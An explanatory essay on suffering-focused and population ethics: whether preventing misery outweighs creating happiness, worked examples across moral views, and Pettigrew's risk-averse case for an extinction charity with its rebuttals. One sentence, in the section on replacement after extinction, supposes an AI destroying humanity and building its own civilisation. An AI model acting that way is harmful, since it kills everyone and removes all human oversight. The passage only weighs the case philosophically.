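Many people think preventing misery matters more than creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe several ideas behind this, including that helping people who exist is more important than adding happy ones. Someone who holds this view would relieve a million people in pain rather than create ten million happy new people. On this view, a miserable life harms the person who lives it, but nobody is harmed by never existing.

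A more radical idea, found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, is that happiness is simply the absence of suffering. When we lack pleasure we begin to crave it, and this craving is a form of suffering that pleasure temporarily relieves. Pleasure is then useful in the way a painkiller is, but creating a happy person does no good in itself, because there was no craving to relieve before they existed. The best possible total is zero, so a world with a trillion blissful lives and a single headache is worse than an empty one, which most people would find very hard to accept.

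Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They would end ongoing extreme suffering before creating more happy people or making comfortable people more comfortable. Sotala and Gloor add that prioritarians might worry especially about technology that could create states of mind worse than biology now allows. But if the extra weight given to the worse off is finite, enough happiness can still outweigh the suffering.

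On rights-based views, it matters how suffering comes about. Keeping a mind in agony with no way out would violate its right to control its own life, so a slave economy is wrong whatever its total welfare. Some philosophers extend rights to animals, but nobody violates the rights of fish that starve soon after hatching, even if most of the bad lives are theirs and the total is just as negative.

Many people also believe that we have no duty to create happy people, although it would be wrong to create miserable ones. This belief is hard to turn into a ranking of worlds. Suppose adding a happy person makes a world neither better nor worse. A world with an extra person whose wellbeing is +5 is then exactly as good as the world without her, and so is a world where her wellbeing is +10. The two worlds that include her must therefore be equally good, yet she is clearly better off in the second.

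Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that the suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life. The happiness in it can permit us to create it, but can't require us to. A couple may therefore have a child who will be mostly happy, even though every life contains some suffering, and they may also stay childless. If happiness couldn't permit creating such a life, the view would come close to antinatalism, on which having children is wrong.

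Pummer's view also covers choices that change who will exist. If a policy changes who is alive in 200 years, the people alive then can't complain that it made them worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Pummer argues that we can still have a duty to bring about the lives with less suffering. On this view, we have a strong reason to prevent a miserable civilisation in the distant future but no duty to found a happy one.

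### One history, several verdicts

Suppose that history so far contains as many good lives as bad ones, with total welfare of zero, and a government has to decide whether to settle a distant planet. If it doesn't, nobody will ever live there. If it does, 40 million settlers will have lives worth +10 each. They will create and own 60 million digital workers, who will have lives worth −5 each and no way to leave. Bad lives would then outnumber good ones by 20 million, so the settlement would produce pan-generational net suffering as Sotala and Gloor define it.

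| View | Assessment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 400 million − 300 million = +100 million | Settle |
| Prioritarianism, with welfare below zero counting double | 400 million − 600 million = −200 million | Don't settle |
| Happiness as the absence of suffering | 0 − 300 million = −300 million | Don't settle |
| Threshold view, if no life is bad enough to cross the threshold | +100 million | Settle |
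| Rights-based views | The settlers own the workers | Don't settle |
| Pummer's view | Happiness can't require anyone to create the settlers | No duty to settle |

If the settlers' lives were worth +20 each, the prioritarian sum would rise to +200 million and prioritarians would approve. The third verdict would stay the same however happy the settlers were. If the workers' lives were terrible enough to cross the threshold, supporters of the threshold view would refuse too. The rights-based objection depends on the ownership, so making the settlers happier wouldn't answer it.

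### Is it worse than extinction?

Classical utilitarians and people who give suffering extra weight both consider a future with negative total welfare worse than no future. Preventing extinction isn't necessarily bad on either view, because it keeps good futures possible as well as bad ones, and nobody knows in advance which will follow.

How extinction would happen also matters. In a talk, Parfit imagined everyone choosing to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. Pessimists would say nobody has done anything wrong, because most lives contain too much suffering to impose on anyone. Parfit thought this view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries. But someone who agrees with the pessimists about this case can still object to an extinction that kills billions of people who want to live.

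Human extinction might not leave the universe empty, either. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would replace us at more than 50% if most other mammals survive, and the chance that aliens would do so otherwise at around 50%. If both chances are exactly 50%, there is only a 25% chance that nobody takes our place. Let $H$ be the expected value of a human future and $A$ the expected value of a replacement. Preventing extinction is then worth

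$$H - 0.75A.$$

| Human future | Replacement | Value of preventing extinction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| +10 | +10 | +2.5 |
| +6 | +10 | −1.5 |
| −10 | −10 | −2.5 |
| −10 | −20 | +5 |

The first row matches MacAskill's example, in which allowing for equally good replacements makes preventing extinction worth 75% less. In the last row, extinction is worth preventing even though the human future would be bad, because the replacement would probably be worse. Knowing whether humanity's future would be good or bad is therefore not enough to tell whether our extinction would make the universe better or worse.

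If an AI destroyed humanity, it would probably build a civilisation of its own. MacAskill notes that anyone who objects to this for the sake of the distant future must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, not merely that some civilisation is better than none.

### Risk aversion and the case for extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that longtermists who dislike risk may have to prefer extinction. In the paper's example, someone with money to give can do nothing, donate to a charity that works for a long and happy future, or donate to an imaginary one that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinary happiness. The last two columns show how each donation would change the probability of each future, in units of one in ten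 billion.

| Future | Value | Chance now | Happy-future charity | Extinction charity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Middling | $10^{13}$ | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinct within a century | $10^{6}$ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

Pettigrew admits that the probabilities are speculative. The crucial assumption is that efforts to secure a long, happy future also make a long, miserable one slightly more likely, because they may succeed only in making the future long. His argument has four premises:

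1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct theory of rational choice recommends when we measure outcomes by their impartial value.
2. The correct theory is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows people to give worse outcomes extra weight.
3. Each of us should apply it with our own attitude to risk, provided that the attitude is reasonable.
4. Applied to our situation by a moderately risk-averse person, it ranks the extinction charity first.

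In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome is

$$R(\text{chance of at least this outcome}) - R(\text{chance of a better one}),$$

where $R$ describes the person's attitude to risk. If $R(x) = x$, the weights are ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew uses $R(x) = x^n$, with $n$ above 1.5. At $n = 1.5$, a birdwatcher would consider a guarantee of seeing about 35 new species as good as a 50% chance of seeing 100.

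At that level, the weight of the long, happy future falls from one in a million to one in a billion, while the weight of the miserable one rises from one in a billion to 1.5 in a billion. The happy-future charity gains about two billion units by ordinary expected value but loses about 1.5 billion by risk-weighted value. The extinction charity gains about three billion by risk-weighted value.

A second version of the argument is meant to apply even to people who like risk. Pettigrew imagines someone who is leading eight hikers roped together and can't consult them. Five of the eight would accept a risk of serious injury to reach the summit, and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back. If he is right, people who make dangerous decisions for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, and the decision here affects everyone who might live in the future.

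Pettigrew discusses several replies. One is to give extra value to art and science in the happy future, with nothing equally bad in the miserable one. He accepts that enough extra value would reverse the result, but finds this ad hoc. Another reply is that people want humanity to continue, and he answers that they want it to continue well.

A more technical reply is that Buchak's theory can lead people to choose badly. Suppose that on each of two trips, the birdwatcher can see 49 new species for certain or gamble on seeing either 100 or none, and that exactly one of the two gambles would succeed. If she takes the safe option both times, she sees 98 species, although gambling both times would guarantee 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices from the start, she can plan them together and gamble on both.

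The argument is more vulnerable to doubts about the numbers. Pettigrew assumes that the extinction charity lowers the probability of the miserable future by as much as that of the happy one, although the happy one starts out a thousand times likelier. If the charity reduced the probabilities of all three futures in which humanity survives by the same proportion, the loss of middling futures would outweigh the benefit of avoiding misery by a factor of about a thousand. The published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), makes the changes proportional, but it also makes the miserable future a hundred times likelier and the middling one a hundred times less valuable, which restores the conclusion. Pettigrew says there that he remains agnostic about what to conclude, and many readers will see the result as a reason to reject one of the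 premises.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object to using other people's attitudes to risk. They suggest that if people feel the leader should turn back, a more natural explanation is a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. They don't claim that such a duty exists. The explanation also fits the common view that a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has consented, without first finding out how cautious the patient generally is.

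Attitudes to risk are especially hard to use as a guide when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose that a child you have in your twenties is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up to dislike risk. If you wait until your thirties, you will have a different child, who is certain to be fairly satisfied but will grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude favours waiting and the second's favours the gamble, so either choice is wrong by the attitude of the child you end up having.

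Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that fear of a miserable future supports hastening extinction. They argue that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making good or middling futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. The painless end that Pettigrew imagines is also impossible to bring about. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that it would need everyone on Earth to take part. Any realistic attempt would involve violence or disaster, and could leave survivors with more conflict and less cooperation, which would make a long, miserable future more likely.

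Their last example shows that avoiding risk and avoiding suffering can require opposite choices. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on Earth and on a second planet will both become dystopias, and a 70% chance that both will become utopias. Humanity can die out now, or wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent the other civilisation from arising. If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and $R(x) = x^2$, dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. A person who considers the gamble unacceptable on either planet should therefore give up the chance to prevent it on the second, which is a strange conclusion for someone motivated by fear of a terrible future.

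### Who bears the risk, and for whose benefit?

Even if we reject Pettigrew's conclusion, a measure against extinction can make a miserable future more likely. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, asks when it is acceptable to impose such a risk. It seems right for a driver to speed an injured stranger to hospital to prevent lifelong pain, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. It would be wrong to endanger them in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad a "pure benefit", and thinks exposing people to great harm for one is especially hard to justify.

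Settling space to create happy people fits this description. The people at risk can't consent, and they aren't the ones who might benefit, because a happy future and a miserable one would contain different individuals. Knutsson doubts that a lack of happy people is bad, and doesn't regard a lifeless planet as a disaster. But the argument about imposing risk doesn't depend on these views.

However, almost any major policy changes who will be born and exposes some of them to harm, so a strict ban on imposing such risks would rule out nearly everything governments do. Knutsson thinks good enough reasons can justify imposing them. Preventing extinction also protects people who are alive now, and saving them from death prevents a harm rather than providing a pure benefit. Knutsson counts each death as a personal disaster, so ten billion deaths are far worse than ten million, but he sees no separate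 moral loss in extinction itself. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also lower the risk of vast suffering, or at least not raise it.

The same principles count against promoting extinction. It would kill billions of people without their consent, and on rights-based views a better total wouldn't excuse that. Classical utilitarians would be making an irreversible choice without knowing whether the future would have been good. People who care most about suffering also have practical reasons to refuse. Others would fight back, and Knutsson describes conflict as perhaps the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering. A group that openly worked for extinction would also lose the trust it needs to persuade governments and AI companies to take suffering seriously.

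### Measures that lower both risks

If some people spend a million dollars to reduce the risk of extinction and others spend a million to reduce the risk of vast suffering, some of one group's work may undo the other's. Sotala and Gloor propose that the two groups cooperate on measures that reduce at least one of the risks without increasing the other.

Let $e$ be the chance of extinction and $n$ the chance that a surviving civilisation ends with a negative total. The overall chance of a surviving civilisation with a negative total is

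$$(1-e)\,n.$$

If $e$ is 10% and $n$ is 5%, the overall chance is 4.5%. A measure that cuts $e$ to 9% and leaves $n$ unchanged raises it to 4.55%. If the measure also lowers $n$ to 4.9%, the overall chance falls to about 4.46%. A measure that lowers $e$ can therefore lower the overall chance too, instead of raising it, if it also slightly improves the prospects of surviving civilisations.

Preventing a war between great powers might reduce the risks of both extinction and vast suffering, since such a war could kill everyone or bring a cruel regime to power. Knutsson also suggests better political institutions and AI safety mechanisms that guard against both. He recommends helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that make them better able to defend themselves, which relieves suffering now and may discourage later attacks. But strengthening one side can also escalate a war, so such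 help won't always reduce the risks.

Knutsson would like people to become more compassionate and more cautious, which most moral views can support. He also hopes they will be content with the current number of people and with uninhabited planets. Classical utilitarians would be less willing to cooperate on the second goal, because they regard empty planets as a waste.

### Can later happiness make up for earlier suffering?

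In *On what matters*, Parfit (2011) was inclined to believe that the past contained more happiness than suffering, and so had been worth it in hedonistic terms. If he was wrong, a classical utilitarian can still hope that net happiness in the future will outweigh the net suffering of the past. For example, a past of −10 followed by a future of +15 gives history a total value of +5.

The obvious objection to offsetting past suffering with later happiness is that the people who suffered receive nothing. Someone who has a painful operation and then enjoys 30 healthy years is better off overall, but a woman who died in agony in 1349 gains nothing from someone else's happiness in the year 3000, even though that happiness raises the total.

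Parfit largely concedes this at the end of the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). He writes that our successors might create worlds that, "though failing to justify past suffering", would give everyone, including those who suffered most, reasons to be glad that the universe exists. A reason to be glad is weaker than compensation. A parent who dies in a famine might be glad to know that her children's descendants will flourish. It is harder to see what reason a tortured prisoner would have if he cared about no one who came later, and a baby or a hen can't take comfort in the future.

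The objection counts against causing or permitting suffering now on the grounds that other people's happiness will make up for it later. We can accept it and still try to make the future happy, because past suffering will stay the same whatever we do.
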